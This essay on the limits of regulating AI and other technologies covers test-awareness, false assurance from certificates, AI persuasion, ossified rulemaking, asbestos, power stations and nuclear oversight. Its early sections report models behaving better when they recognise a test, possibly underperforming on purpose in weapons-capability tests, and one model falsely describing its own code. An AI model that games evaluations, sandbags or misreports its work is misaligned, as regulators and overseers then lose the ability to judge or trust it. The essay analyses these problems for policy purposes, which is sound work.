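A safety test can mislead a regulator if the model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that one model does this. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task, but in only 7% when its instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, on one task, and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a regulator using a test that the model recognised would have underestimated how often it took the shortcut by a factor of about five.

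OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

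The models' scores depended on what they inferred the test was for. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it mistook the test for one about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick. In a further experiment, telling models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose raised their scores substantially and telling them the wrong one lowered them substantially.

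The result suits OpenAI, because it implies that its models are safer than their scores suggest. Hsu and Arnesen also matched test cases to real ones only roughly. But their work and peralice's experiment together mean that a regulator cannot correct test scores for awareness by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. With gaps like those they found, a model that passes 50% of a test might pass 60% of the time in real use, or 87%. A regulator that required a score of 80% could wrongly refuse one model and wrongly approve another.

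A model might also do badly on purpose when officials test whether it can help make a weapon, where a low score counts as a pass. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic considers this possible. A model could hide an ability because someone had instructed it to, or to improve its chances of release. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

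More realistic tests help for a while. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper from June 2026, describes a test in which a new model continues real conversations that have had identifying details removed. A regulator would need the company's records to run this test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that models can still notice inconsistencies in such simulations, and that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next.

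Companies now report these testing problems themselves, so an official who took a passing result at face value in December 2026 would be making a technocratic error, whereas one who did so in 2023 might have been unlucky.

### Who stops being careful

A certificate based on a bad test can do more harm than no certificate, because people who trust it take fewer precautions. A hospital that would otherwise have tried the model on fictional patient records first may connect it directly to real ones. The developer's security team may lose the argument for expensive monitoring, and an insurer may stop asking how customers use the model. Under Ball's certification scheme, some victims would also lose the right to sue.

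Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and each would do one unit of harm if nobody took precautions. Without certificates, users are careful and prevent 80% of the harm, so two units remain. A regulator then introduces a test that catches six of the ten dangerous models. The other four receive certificates, users stop taking precautions, and the harm rises to four units. If users respond this way, certificates increase harm whenever the share of dangerous models the test misses (here 40%) is larger than the share of harm that precautions failed to prevent (here 20%). Users do avoid unnecessary precautions on the harmless models, which may matter a lot if the harm is small.

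Credit ratings gave false assurance before the 2008 financial crisis. Under American rules, a bank typically had to hold $4 of capital against $100 of home loans, but only $1.60 against $100 of top-rated securities made from such loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate, reported in 2011 that the rating agency Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006. Investors and banks had relied on the grade instead of examining the loans.

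METR wrote that the public should not treat its review of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, partly because OpenAI had the legal right to block some of its conclusions. A government certificate would probably not carry such a warning, because its purpose is to let people rely on it.

Passing the test is still some evidence that a model is safe. Suppose the test in the example also wrongly fails five of the 90 harmless models. Then 89 models pass, of which four are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 4.5%. Of the 11 models that fail, six are dangerous, so a failure raises the chance to 55%. If three of those six dangerous models recognise the test and hide the danger, the chance after a pass is 7.6%. If all six do, a pass no longer lowers the chance of danger.

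Even the 4.5% is too high when a disaster would do 99 times as much harm as the model would do good, because the regulator should then approve a model only if the risk is below 1%. In such a case, a failed test is enough to reject the model, but a pass should lead to further investigation. Scores are more useful for comparing models. OpenAI says models that did better in its test of warnings also tended to do better in real use.

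### A system more capable than its regulator

In the cases so far, officials could have found the fault with enough money and care. They may not be able to when the AI system understands the subject better than they do. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that forcing companies to disclose more, the usual remedy for a regulator's ignorance, stops working in that situation.

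Rost starts with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether an offender will commit another crime. Its maker keeps the method secret, but it is a simple statistical model, so any statistician could assess it if a court ordered the maker to publish it. Disclosure helps less with the more than 1,250 AI medical devices that the FDA has authorised, because its staff cannot examine them all closely. In Rost's view, disclosure fails when a system changes its behaviour in response to oversight, because an evaluator may have all of the model's parameters and training records and still not know what it will do when nobody is testing it. Disclosure also fails when a company writes the standard, runs the test and interprets the result, because nobody outside the company can use what it discloses.

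On this account, disclosure fails because the system can adapt to oversight, not simply because it is intelligent. A program that predicts protein shapes better than any scientist would still be easy to regulate, but a less capable system that responded strategically to inspectors would not.

Rost alone rated the six forms of oversight in his sample. The weakest institutions also oversee the most capable systems, so he cannot tell whether the weakness or the capability causes the trouble, and he presents his conclusions as hypotheses. Anthropic's 43% figure also counts against the strongest version of his argument. It came from examining the model's internal state, so access to a system that adapts can still reveal something the system does not mention. But such methods are imperfect, and they did not show how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour.

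Rost is more hopeful about the power to shut a system down, because a regulator can give that order without understanding how the system works. But the regulator still has to know when to give it, and one who cannot tell a dangerous system from a harmless one will use the power too late or too often.

### Taking advice from AI

Officials who cannot keep up with the systems they regulate will be tempted to ask other AI systems for help. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026). In their experiments, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

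The experts in these experiments did the persuading, so the results do not show that experts are easy to persuade. An official with a week to decide, a file to consult and sceptical colleagues is also better able to resist persuasion than someone asked for a donation. But the findings undermine the common safeguard of having a human expert argue against the AI's advice before the official decides, because the AI might win that argument even when it is wrong.

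An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Suppose an AI system gives an official a briefing with 40 claims, four of them false, and she has time to check five, picked at random. She has about a 43% chance of finding at least one false claim.

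Peralice was nearly misled in this way. When reading some of Fable 5.2's work, peralice first thought the grading program had wrongly flagged the model for cheating. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had falsely described what its own code did.

If an agency asked a company's model whether to approve that company's next model, bad advice could be a mistake or, if the company had trained the model to favour its own products, a form of capture. The agency would struggle to tell which. It could also ask a competitor's model, but that model might be biased against the company.

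### Checking an answer without being able to find it

The usual reply is that a regulator does not need to be as capable as the AI system it regulates, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Few people could work out which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 and 97 do. An AI system that claims to have found a flaw in a bank's software can prove it by breaking into a copy of it.

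There is some evidence that this extends to harder questions. Akbir Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had two AI models argue for different answers to questions about stories that the human judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But one debater always defended the right answer, and the judges could see which quotations from the story were genuine. An agency has neither guarantee when it asks two models whether a third is safe. If the two come from the same developer, they may miss the same problems. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes Anthropic on similar grounds, because its evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they assess.

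Checking tests for faults can also be hard. Three engineers approved each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, yet at least 82 were faulty. AI agents can help, as they did in the audit of SWE-bench Pro, but they found fewer faults there than the engineers did.

The more serious limit is that safety regulators mostly need to know that something is absent. A successful break-in proves that a flaw exists, but no demonstration can prove that a large program has no flaws left or that a model would never deceive its users. A capable system could give an official many true, checkable facts in favour of its own release and leave out one that would have changed the official's decision.

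A regulator can respond by basing more of its rules on things its inspectors can check. For example, they can confirm that the machine a model runs on is not connected to any outside network, even if they cannot confirm that the model would never copy itself to another company's computers. Such a rule gives up more as models become more useful, because most customers want a model that can use the internet.

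## Rules that outlive their purpose

A compute threshold that suits this year's models may be useless in two years and need changing, because better methods let smaller training runs produce the same abilities. A regulator may be unable to write rules as fast as new dangers appear, or to get rid of rules it already has. Lawyers call both problems ossification, but they lead to different mistakes. If an agency needs four years to write a rule on models that copy themselves, it will wrongly approve dangerous models in the meantime. Being unable to drop a worthless test delays the release of harmless models.

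In the United States, an agency generally has to follow the same procedure to repeal a rule as to make one, so a slow procedure delays both. But old rules also survive because somebody profits from them, and in those cases a faster procedure may not get them repealed.

### How American rulemaking slowed down

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency making a rule usually publishes a proposal, considers public comments and issues a final rule with a short statement of its purpose. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that later additions had made this simple procedure rigid and burdensome.

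He put most of the blame on the courts. From the early 1970s, federal judges began to give rules a "hard look", which meant an agency had to explain its choices in detail, consider alternatives and answer every significant objection. A company that disliked a rule could hire consultants to attack each technical detail, and the agency had to answer every attack, because a judge might send the whole rule back if it missed one. Presidents required cost-benefit analyses, which White House staff checked. Congress required studies of the effects on small businesses and, for some agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), hearings at which companies could cross-examine witnesses.

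If McGarity was right, agencies would make fewer rules, take longer over them and abandon more of them halfway. They would also turn to methods that avoid the rulemaking procedure, such as informal guidance or action against one company at a time. In *Justice Denied*, his testimony to a Senate committee, McGarity (2013) gave the example of the federal car safety agency, which had largely stopped writing rules unless a statute required them, and ordered recalls of defective cars instead.

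He also told the senators that an agency that has fought for years over a rule has every reason not to reopen it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review its main air-quality standards every five years, but it has rarely finished a review unless a lawsuit forced it to.

### Forty years of rules at the Interior Department

Most of the early evidence for ossification came from case studies of notoriously slow rules. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, looked at ordinary ones too. They collected all 2,792 rules that the Department of the Interior proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990 and matched each with its final version. The department's agencies regulate subjects as different as endangered species, mining and national parks. They then compared the years up to 1975 with the years after, when McGarity's obstacles were supposed to be in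 place.

| | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
| Final rules finished within 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final rules finished within a year | About 90% | About 65% |

Rules took longer in the second period, but the department produced over 50% more of them a year than it had between 1955 and 1975, and it abandoned hardly any more than before. Only 17 rules in the collection took five years or longer. As far as the researchers could measure, agencies did not switch to issuing rules without public comment.

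Some of the extra time may have been well spent. The National Park Service's average final rule grew from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959 the Service could dismiss the public's comments on a rule by saying it had considered "all relevant matters presented". In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words responding to comments on signs and structures in one Washington park.

Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for ossification as a widespread problem was weak. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites earlier work with similar findings, including a study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and delay. In *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), Yackee and Yackee surveyed 1,460 heads of state agencies and again found that agencies were issuing numerous rules. The survey is relevant to AI because states wrote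 the main American AI laws, though agency heads may describe their own agencies too favorably.

The rising number of rules is weaker evidence than it looks that the extra procedures didn't slow the department's rulemaking. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, and protecting species under it soon made up much of that rulemaking. The department might have made even more rules without the extra procedures.

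Pierce (2014), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, calls himself a "non-neutral observer" and raises two further objections. The study he criticizes measures time from when an agency publishes its proposal, although the agency may already have spent years preparing a text that can survive in court. He says studies that include this period put the total at six to eight years. He also objects that most of the Interior Department's rules were uncontroversial, whereas ossification affects rules with large economic consequences.

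By 2013 McGarity had conceded much of this. He accepted that the process worked reasonably well for minor rules and even for many major ones, and limited his claim to "high stakes" rules, which companies will spend heavily to fight. This narrower claim is more plausible but harder to test. If researchers recognise a high-stakes rule by how hard companies fought it, they will find that such rules are slow. The remaining disagreement is small, but it covers AI regulation, because McGarity's definition includes rules that start a new regulatory programme or set an expensive precedent, and the first binding rule on frontier models would do both.

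### Asbestos and 62,000 other chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but it let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without review. Exempting existing products from a new rule is called grandfathering. It was hard to avoid in 1976 because, even at 1,000 reviews a year, the EPA would have needed about 62 years to review them all.

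The Act did let the EPA restrict an old chemical that posed an unreasonable risk. But the agency generally needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order a company to run the tests that would provide such evidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

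Asbestos was one of the five. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979 and banned most uses ten years later. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban because the EPA had not shown that it had chosen the "least burdensome" way to control the risk. The court's objection was reasonable for some products, since the EPA had defended spending $23.7 million to save less than a third of a life. But the ruling required the agency to compare so many alternatives that for decades it stopped trying to ban old chemicals under this part of the Act.

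Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016. The EPA finished its first evaluation of asbestos under the new law in 2020. In March 2024 it banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the last kind in American commerce, but gave some chlorine plants up to twelve years to comply.

The chlorine industry had the clearest interest in keeping asbestos legal, because many of its plants used asbestos filters. Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* (2025) reports that Olin, a large producer, warned of chlorine shortages and joined the court challenge to the new rule. Olin's warning may have been sincere, but producers that had already switched to other filters stood to gain from the ban. The original grandfathering also helped makers of old chemicals, since safer substitutes had to go through a review the older products had skipped.

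The new rule has survived so far without a court approving it. On 19 November 2026 the appeals court dismissed the challenges from industry and health groups because none had properly proved that the rule harmed them, according to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026). Two months earlier the same court had struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* (2026) calls this the first appeal decision on such a rule since the 2016 reform. The judges again criticised the EPA for not properly considering alternatives.

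The EPA's method of assessment contributed to that defeat, along with procedure. In 2020 the agency had assessed methylene chloride separately for 53 uses. It then withdrew that assessment and judged the chemical as a whole, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026). The court held that the law requires a judgement on each use, so the EPA might have kept a narrower rule. Even so, the EPA began regulating asbestos in 1979 but did not get a lasting ban until 2024, and it needed Congress to change the law first.

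### Why dirty power stations stayed open

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new power stations to meet national emission standards but largely exempted existing ones. The economist Robert Stavins analysed rules of this kind in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006). He accepted that they can make sense at first, because building pollution controls into a new plant often costs less than adding them to an old one. But they also make new plants more expensive, which gives owners a reason to keep the old ones.

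Suppose an old power station costs $40 million a year to run and emits 10,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. A new one would cost $38 million a year, including construction, and emit 4,000 tonnes, so the owner plans to replace the old one. The government then requires filters on new stations only. These would cut the new station's emissions to 1,000 tonnes but raise its cost to $44 million. The owner cancels the project, and emissions stay at 10,000 tonnes, which is 6,000 more than they would have been without the rule.

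The measured effects are less dramatic. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue studied 44 American electricity companies between 1969 and 1983. They found that the difference in treatment had raised the average age of the companies' equipment by about three years, but they found no significant increase in emissions. James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram examined a later part of the law, which could end an old plant's exemption if its owner made a major modification. Owners at risk of losing the exemption spent less on their plants, but the researchers detected no effect on emissions.

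The exemption nevertheless lasted far longer than its supporters in 1970 had expected. According to the GAO, power-station units that had started up before 1978 produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010 and 75% of the sulphur dioxide. They emitted almost four times as much sulphur dioxide per megawatt-hour as newer units. Some old units would have stayed open anyway, so the exemption does not explain the whole difference.

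Owners of old plants gained from the stricter rules for new ones, and so did the places where the old plants operated. B. Peter Pashigian found in 1985 that members of Congress from the older industrial regions were more likely to support strict limits on new pollution in areas with clean air, which made it harder for factories to move there. Nobody represented power stations that did not yet exist. Stavins recommended treating old and new plants alike, for example by requiring all of them to hold tradable permits for their emissions. Congress had done this for sulphur dioxide in 1990, and emissions from power stations fell by about two-thirds over the next 20 years, though other rules contributed.

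### Europe postpones its own rules

The EU's AI Act imposes its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices.

When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready and that many countries had been slow to appoint the authorities who would enforce the rules. It also wanted to spare companies unnecessary costs. The Commission was right about the standards. It had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish them by April 2025, and they missed that deadline. The Commission then missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance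 on which systems count as high-risk.

The heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had lobbied for the delay, publicly asking for a two-year pause in July 2025. But even without lobbying, officials would have faced a deadline without standards, so this is a weak example of capture. The 2024 timetable was partly a forecasting error, and the slow standards are an example of a system that cannot make rules fast enough.

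The postponement most helped companies that had not prepared, and it removed some of the advantage held by those that had already paid for compliance. Job applicants and borrowers will wait longer for protection, and some may never be protected from the systems now in use. The Act generally exempts a high-risk system that is on the market before the duties begin, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. The postponement extends this exemption to products released during the additional 16 months.

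This exemption creates the same incentive that Bushnell and Wolfram found in power stations. Suppose a company discovers in 2028 that its hiring software undervalues older applicants. A thorough redesign could bring the software under the Act, so the company might make a small repair or do nothing. Public authorities cannot rely on the exemption after August 2030, and for general-purpose models released before August 2025, the limit is August 2027. A similar end date would have prevented much of the trouble with old power stations.

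### Borrowing from old laws

Ramzanali and Lenhart adapted the phrase "regulatory debt" from "technical debt", software engineers' term for hurried patches that make each later change to a program harder. Congress has patched privacy law in this way since the 1970s. The Privacy Act of 1974 bound federal agencies but not companies. A 1988 law protected video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. Companies that collect data these laws don't cover have benefited from the gaps and have had decades to build businesses on them.

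Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* takes almost the opposite view, arguing that old laws are best for new technology, provided they are general. A general law against fraud still applies when someone commits fraud with a chatbot, whereas a statute written for chatbots may soon be obsolete.

A broad law aimed at a kind of harm can last a long time. The FTC's power over deceptive business practices dates from 1938 and applies easily to an AI company that lies about its product. The Video Privacy Protection Act, by contrast, refers to "video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials", so courts had to decide whether it covered streaming. But judges usually apply a broad law after somebody has suffered the harm, which is acceptable for most frauds but not for a model that could help start an epidemic.

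The June export-control order against Anthropic shows another problem with borrowing existing laws to regulate AI. Because the order relied on export law, it covered only foreigners, though an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as easily.

Whether the lack of an AI law counts as ossification depends on when Congress should have acted. If Amodei is right that nobody knew in 2023 what a good law would contain, waiting was reasonable then. By June 2026 he was calling the risks "clearly here", and Congress still had not acted by December.

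### Procedures measured against model releases

Anthropic gave a few organisations access to Mythos in April 2026 and released its successor, Mythos 5, in June. The table shows how many new models one company could release at that two-month interval while a government changes a rule.

| Procedure | Time taken | New models at one every two months |
|---|---|---|
| Period for objections to a new EU compute threshold | 3–6 months | 1–3 |
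| The EU's postponement, from proposal to law | 8 months | 4 |
| A new definition in California, from recommendation to effect | About 12 months | 6 |
| Correction of the 2022 American chip limits | 12 months | 6 |
| EPA's estimate for rewriting the asbestos rule | 30 months | 15 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 19 |
| An economically significant American rule, on Pierce's figures | 6–8 years | 36–48 |

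The comparison exaggerates the problem, because most new models do not make a rule wrong. The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 upset the assumptions behind compute thresholds, but changes of that size are much rarer than releases. Efficiency gains could reduce the compute needed for a given ability from the American threshold to the European one in 25 months at the slowest published rate, or in ten months at a faster one. The procedures in the first two rows could keep up with either rate, but a rule that took as long as the asbestos rewrite would come too late for both.

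The European Commission has the fastest procedure and can amend the European threshold itself. After it consults national experts and adopts a change, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, which they can extend to six. Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect a year later, so a change that passed at the first attempt would also take about a year.

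A quick procedure helps only if officials use it. By December 2026 the Commission had not changed its threshold. The American chip limits are stronger evidence. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign affairs from its comment procedure, and export-control law shields most decisions from ordinary court review. The Commerce Department was therefore free of the main obstacles on McGarity's list, but it took a year to correct the limit on link speed and 18 months to replace the rule that sorted countries into tiers. Even without those obstacles, officials had to find out that the old rule was failing and agree on a new one.

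### Making rules expire

Legislators can try to force a review of old rules with a sunset clause, under which a rule lapses on a set date unless somebody renews it. American states tried this on a large scale after Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. The political scientist Richard Kearney reported in 1990 that 36 states had adopted such laws and that about a third of those states had since suspended or repealed them, often because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its system and gave it a permanent staff. It has abolished about 40 agencies since 1977 and merged or transferred about 50 more.

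Congress has often renewed laws with sunset clauses without changing them much. The Patriot Act of 2001 set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The federal ban on assault weapons, by contrast, lapsed in 2004. Its opponents only had to stop Congress from renewing it, so they did not need a majority to repeal it. A sunset clause in an AI safety law would give companies the same advantage. The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar has argued that temporary tax breaks let politicians collect campaign money from the beneficiaries every time renewal comes up.

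A whole body of rules can expire by accident. Idaho's legislature has to renew the state's administrative rules every year. In 2019 its two chambers disagreed and adjourned without doing so. The governor reissued most of the rules as temporary ones and let about a fifth of the chapters lapse. This probably removed some useless rules quickly, but a government that did the same with safety duties on frontier models would be relying on one official to identify the important ones.

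Scheduled reviews avoid that danger because the old rule stays in force until someone replaces it. However, nothing happens if officials ignore the results. The air-quality reviews suggest that a deadline works best when outsiders can enforce it in court. SB 53 requires an annual recommendation but does not require the legislature to vote on it.

Some numbers in a rule can be set to update automatically. In 1969 Congress created a minimum tax aimed at a small number of rich people who paid no tax, but did not adjust its limits for inflation. The tax reached about 20,000 taxpayers in 1970 and over four million by 2011, and Congress had to keep passing temporary corrections until it tied the limits to inflation in 2013. A compute threshold could similarly be tied to the largest training run, but it would change regardless of how dangerous the models were, so it could not replace a review.

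Drug law may be the most promising model for AI regulation. Chemists can alter a banned drug slightly to make a legal one, much as Nvidia redesigned its chips. Since 1984 the Drug Enforcement Administration has been able to ban a new substance temporarily with 30 days' notice, while it gathers evidence for a permanent ban. In 2018 it used this power to ban all close variants of fentanyl at once. The GAO reported in 2021 that police encounters with new variants had fallen by about 90%, although China had banned them too. Scientists complained that the ban made research on possible medicines harder. An AI regulator with a similar power could lower a threshold within weeks, and would have to justify the change before the temporary order ran out.

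### What slow rules protect

Procedures that delay a rule also make it harder to repeal. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, which the car industry had fought for years. The Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983 because the government had not explained it properly. In that ruling, the Court endorsed a version of the "hard look" that McGarity blames for ossification.

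The Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification* notes that supporters of regulation often complain that rulemaking requirements stifle government. Those supporters have also benefited from the requirements. A count by New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity found that the first Trump administration lost more than three-quarters of the court cases over its agencies' actions. Many of those actions were attempts to delay or repeal rules.

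The asbestos ban also benefited from being slow to change. In June 2025 the EPA told the appeals court that the ban might have gone too far and that the agency wanted to rewrite it, which would have taken 30 months and probably led to more lawsuits. Three weeks later, after protests from opponents of asbestos, the agency dropped the plan, as Star Tribune's *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban* (2025) reports. If officials could have repealed the ban with a signature, the protests might have come too late.

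Stability has less value where no good rule exists yet, because it makes one harder to introduce. Some parts of a rule should also be harder to change than others. A duty to test dangerous models before release should outlast several generations of technology, and lobbyists would have trouble removing it if only the legislature could do so. The numerical threshold for testing will go out of date much sooner, so an agency should be able to change it. But a company that cannot abolish the duty may lobby the agency to raise the threshold until no company has to test its models.

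A legislature could guard against this by letting the agency lower a threshold by temporary order but requiring the full procedure, with published evidence and court review, to raise it. Such a law would deliberately favour false refusals. It would suit models that could cause a catastrophe, but for ordinary software it would slowly produce outdated burdens that are hard to remove.

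## Nuclear regulation as a test of all three diagnoses

Some critics say nuclear regulators were so close to the industry that they let unsafe plants run. Others say regulators added requirements until hardly anyone could afford to build a nuclear plant, and coal and gas plants polluted the air instead. Both groups point to the United States, often to the same agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

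A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms to produce heat, and the fuel keeps producing some heat long after operators shut the reactor down. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. Regulators therefore look closely at pumps, pipes, backup power and the building around the reactor.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to keep it safe. A 1957 study for the AEC estimated that the worst plausible accident would kill 3,400 people. In 1964 the AEC asked for an update, and its scientists found that an accident at one of the larger reactors that companies were planning could kill up to 45,000. The AEC withheld the results until 1973, when it faced the threat of a lawsuit. Hearings in 1972 revealed that several of the AEC's own experts doubted that emergency cooling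 systems would work as the agency's rules assumed.

The AEC's hiding of such results from the public is strong evidence that something other than safety was influencing it, but the influence need not have come from companies. The AEC had spent years and a great deal of public money developing reactors, and its leaders wanted the technology to succeed, so it might have hidden the study even if the companies had never lobbied. Its conduct therefore fits the account of officials who serve themselves at least as well as Stigler's account of an industry that obtains the regulation it wants.

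Congress split the AEC in 1974. From January 1975, the new NRC regulated the industry, while another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, promoted it. The AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC, so the split changed the regulators' instructions more than the personnel.

### Fukushima

Until 2012, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded its backup generators. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

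In July 2012, a parliamentary inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. By 2006 both the regulators and TEPCO knew that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the plant, but the regulators did not make TEPCO act. In the 1990s, when officials were deciding whether plants had to prepare for a long blackout, they asked the companies to help write the justification for not requiring this. The safety agency also learned of American measures for keeping a reactor cool after a terrorist attack but did not tell the companies about them. The inquiry thought these measures might have prevented the accident.

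This case meets the standard of proof for capture better than most. The inquiry found that companies had resisted new safety rules for fear of shutdowns and lawsuits, and it described how they had succeeded.

Some of the failure was about knowledge. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at a plant that could withstand about six. Managers sent the method to a panel of civil engineers for more study, and the company gave the regulators the figure only four days before the disaster. TEPCO concealed the figure or at least delayed reporting it, but the regulators had another warning. In 2009 a seismologist told one of their own panels about a huge tsunami that had struck the same coast in 869. Japanese courts later acquitted TEPCO's former executives of criminal negligence because the judges did not think the executives could have foreseen such a wave with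 enough certainty to shut the plant.

Some economists think Japan then made the opposite mistake. It shut all its reactors for a time and burned more imported fuel, which made electricity more expensive. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2021 that the higher prices led people to heat their homes less, and that more people died as a result than from the accident itself.

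### Seven weeks at Davis-Besse

The NRC was meant to be free of the AEC's conflict of interest. In August 2001, after inspectors found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor in South Carolina, the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to check their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by 31 December, but the agency agreed to let it run until 16 February.

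In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel lid, leaving less than a centimetre of stainless steel lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water.

The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision. He also found that the NRC had informally come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting down a plant. The law required much less proof, since a plant may run only if there is reasonable assurance that it is safe. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the inspector general's conclusions and defended the decision as a reasonable judgement about risk.

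The inspector general described officials as worried about a company's costs, not as having taken favours. Concern for costs is not improper in itself, because a needless shutdown would also harm electricity customers. But FirstEnergy held the most important information, the state of the lid, and in 2006 it admitted that employees had misled the NRC about it. The company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Honest officials would have closed the plant at once if they had known about the corrosion. Concern for costs led the NRC to accept seven weeks of delay, and it considered a delay safe because FirstEnergy had concealed the lid's condition.

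### Harm in proportion to dose

The case that regulators stifled nuclear power usually starts with radiation. An American receives about 6 millisieverts (mSv) in an average year, roughly half from natural sources and most of the rest from medical scans. The NRC limits the dose from a nuclear facility to 1 mSv a year for a member of the public and 50 mSv for a worker.

Regulators assume that the risk of cancer rises in a straight line with dose, and that no dose is so small that it carries no risk. This is the linear no-threshold model. In symbols, the extra risk of dying from cancer is

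*k* × *D*

where *D* is the dose and *k* is about 5% per 1,000 mSv. A dose of 1 mSv then adds a risk of 1 in 20,000. If 20,000 people receive 1 mSv each, the model predicts one death, just as it does if 20 people receive 1,000 mSv each.

A second rule follows from the first. If every dose does some harm, companies should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), not just below the limit. According to WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026), this principle has guided American regulation for 50 years, and other countries have adopted it.

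On paper, the two rules do have a stopping point. NRC guidance values each 1 mSv reduction in a group's total dose at $520. Suppose a repair would expose a crew to a total of 100 mSv, and each shield they install costs $10,000 and halves the remaining dose.

| Shield | Dose it prevents | Cost per mSv prevented | Worth installing at $520? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 mSv | $200 | Yes |
| Second | 25 mSv | $400 | Yes |
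| Third | 12.5 mSv | $800 | No |

The crew should stop after the second shield, but without a binding price, an inspector can always ask why there is no third. According to the model, a third shield would prevent some harm, and $10,000 is cheap compared with a dispute with the regulator. Once one plant has installed a third shield, it is plainly "achievable" at every other plant.

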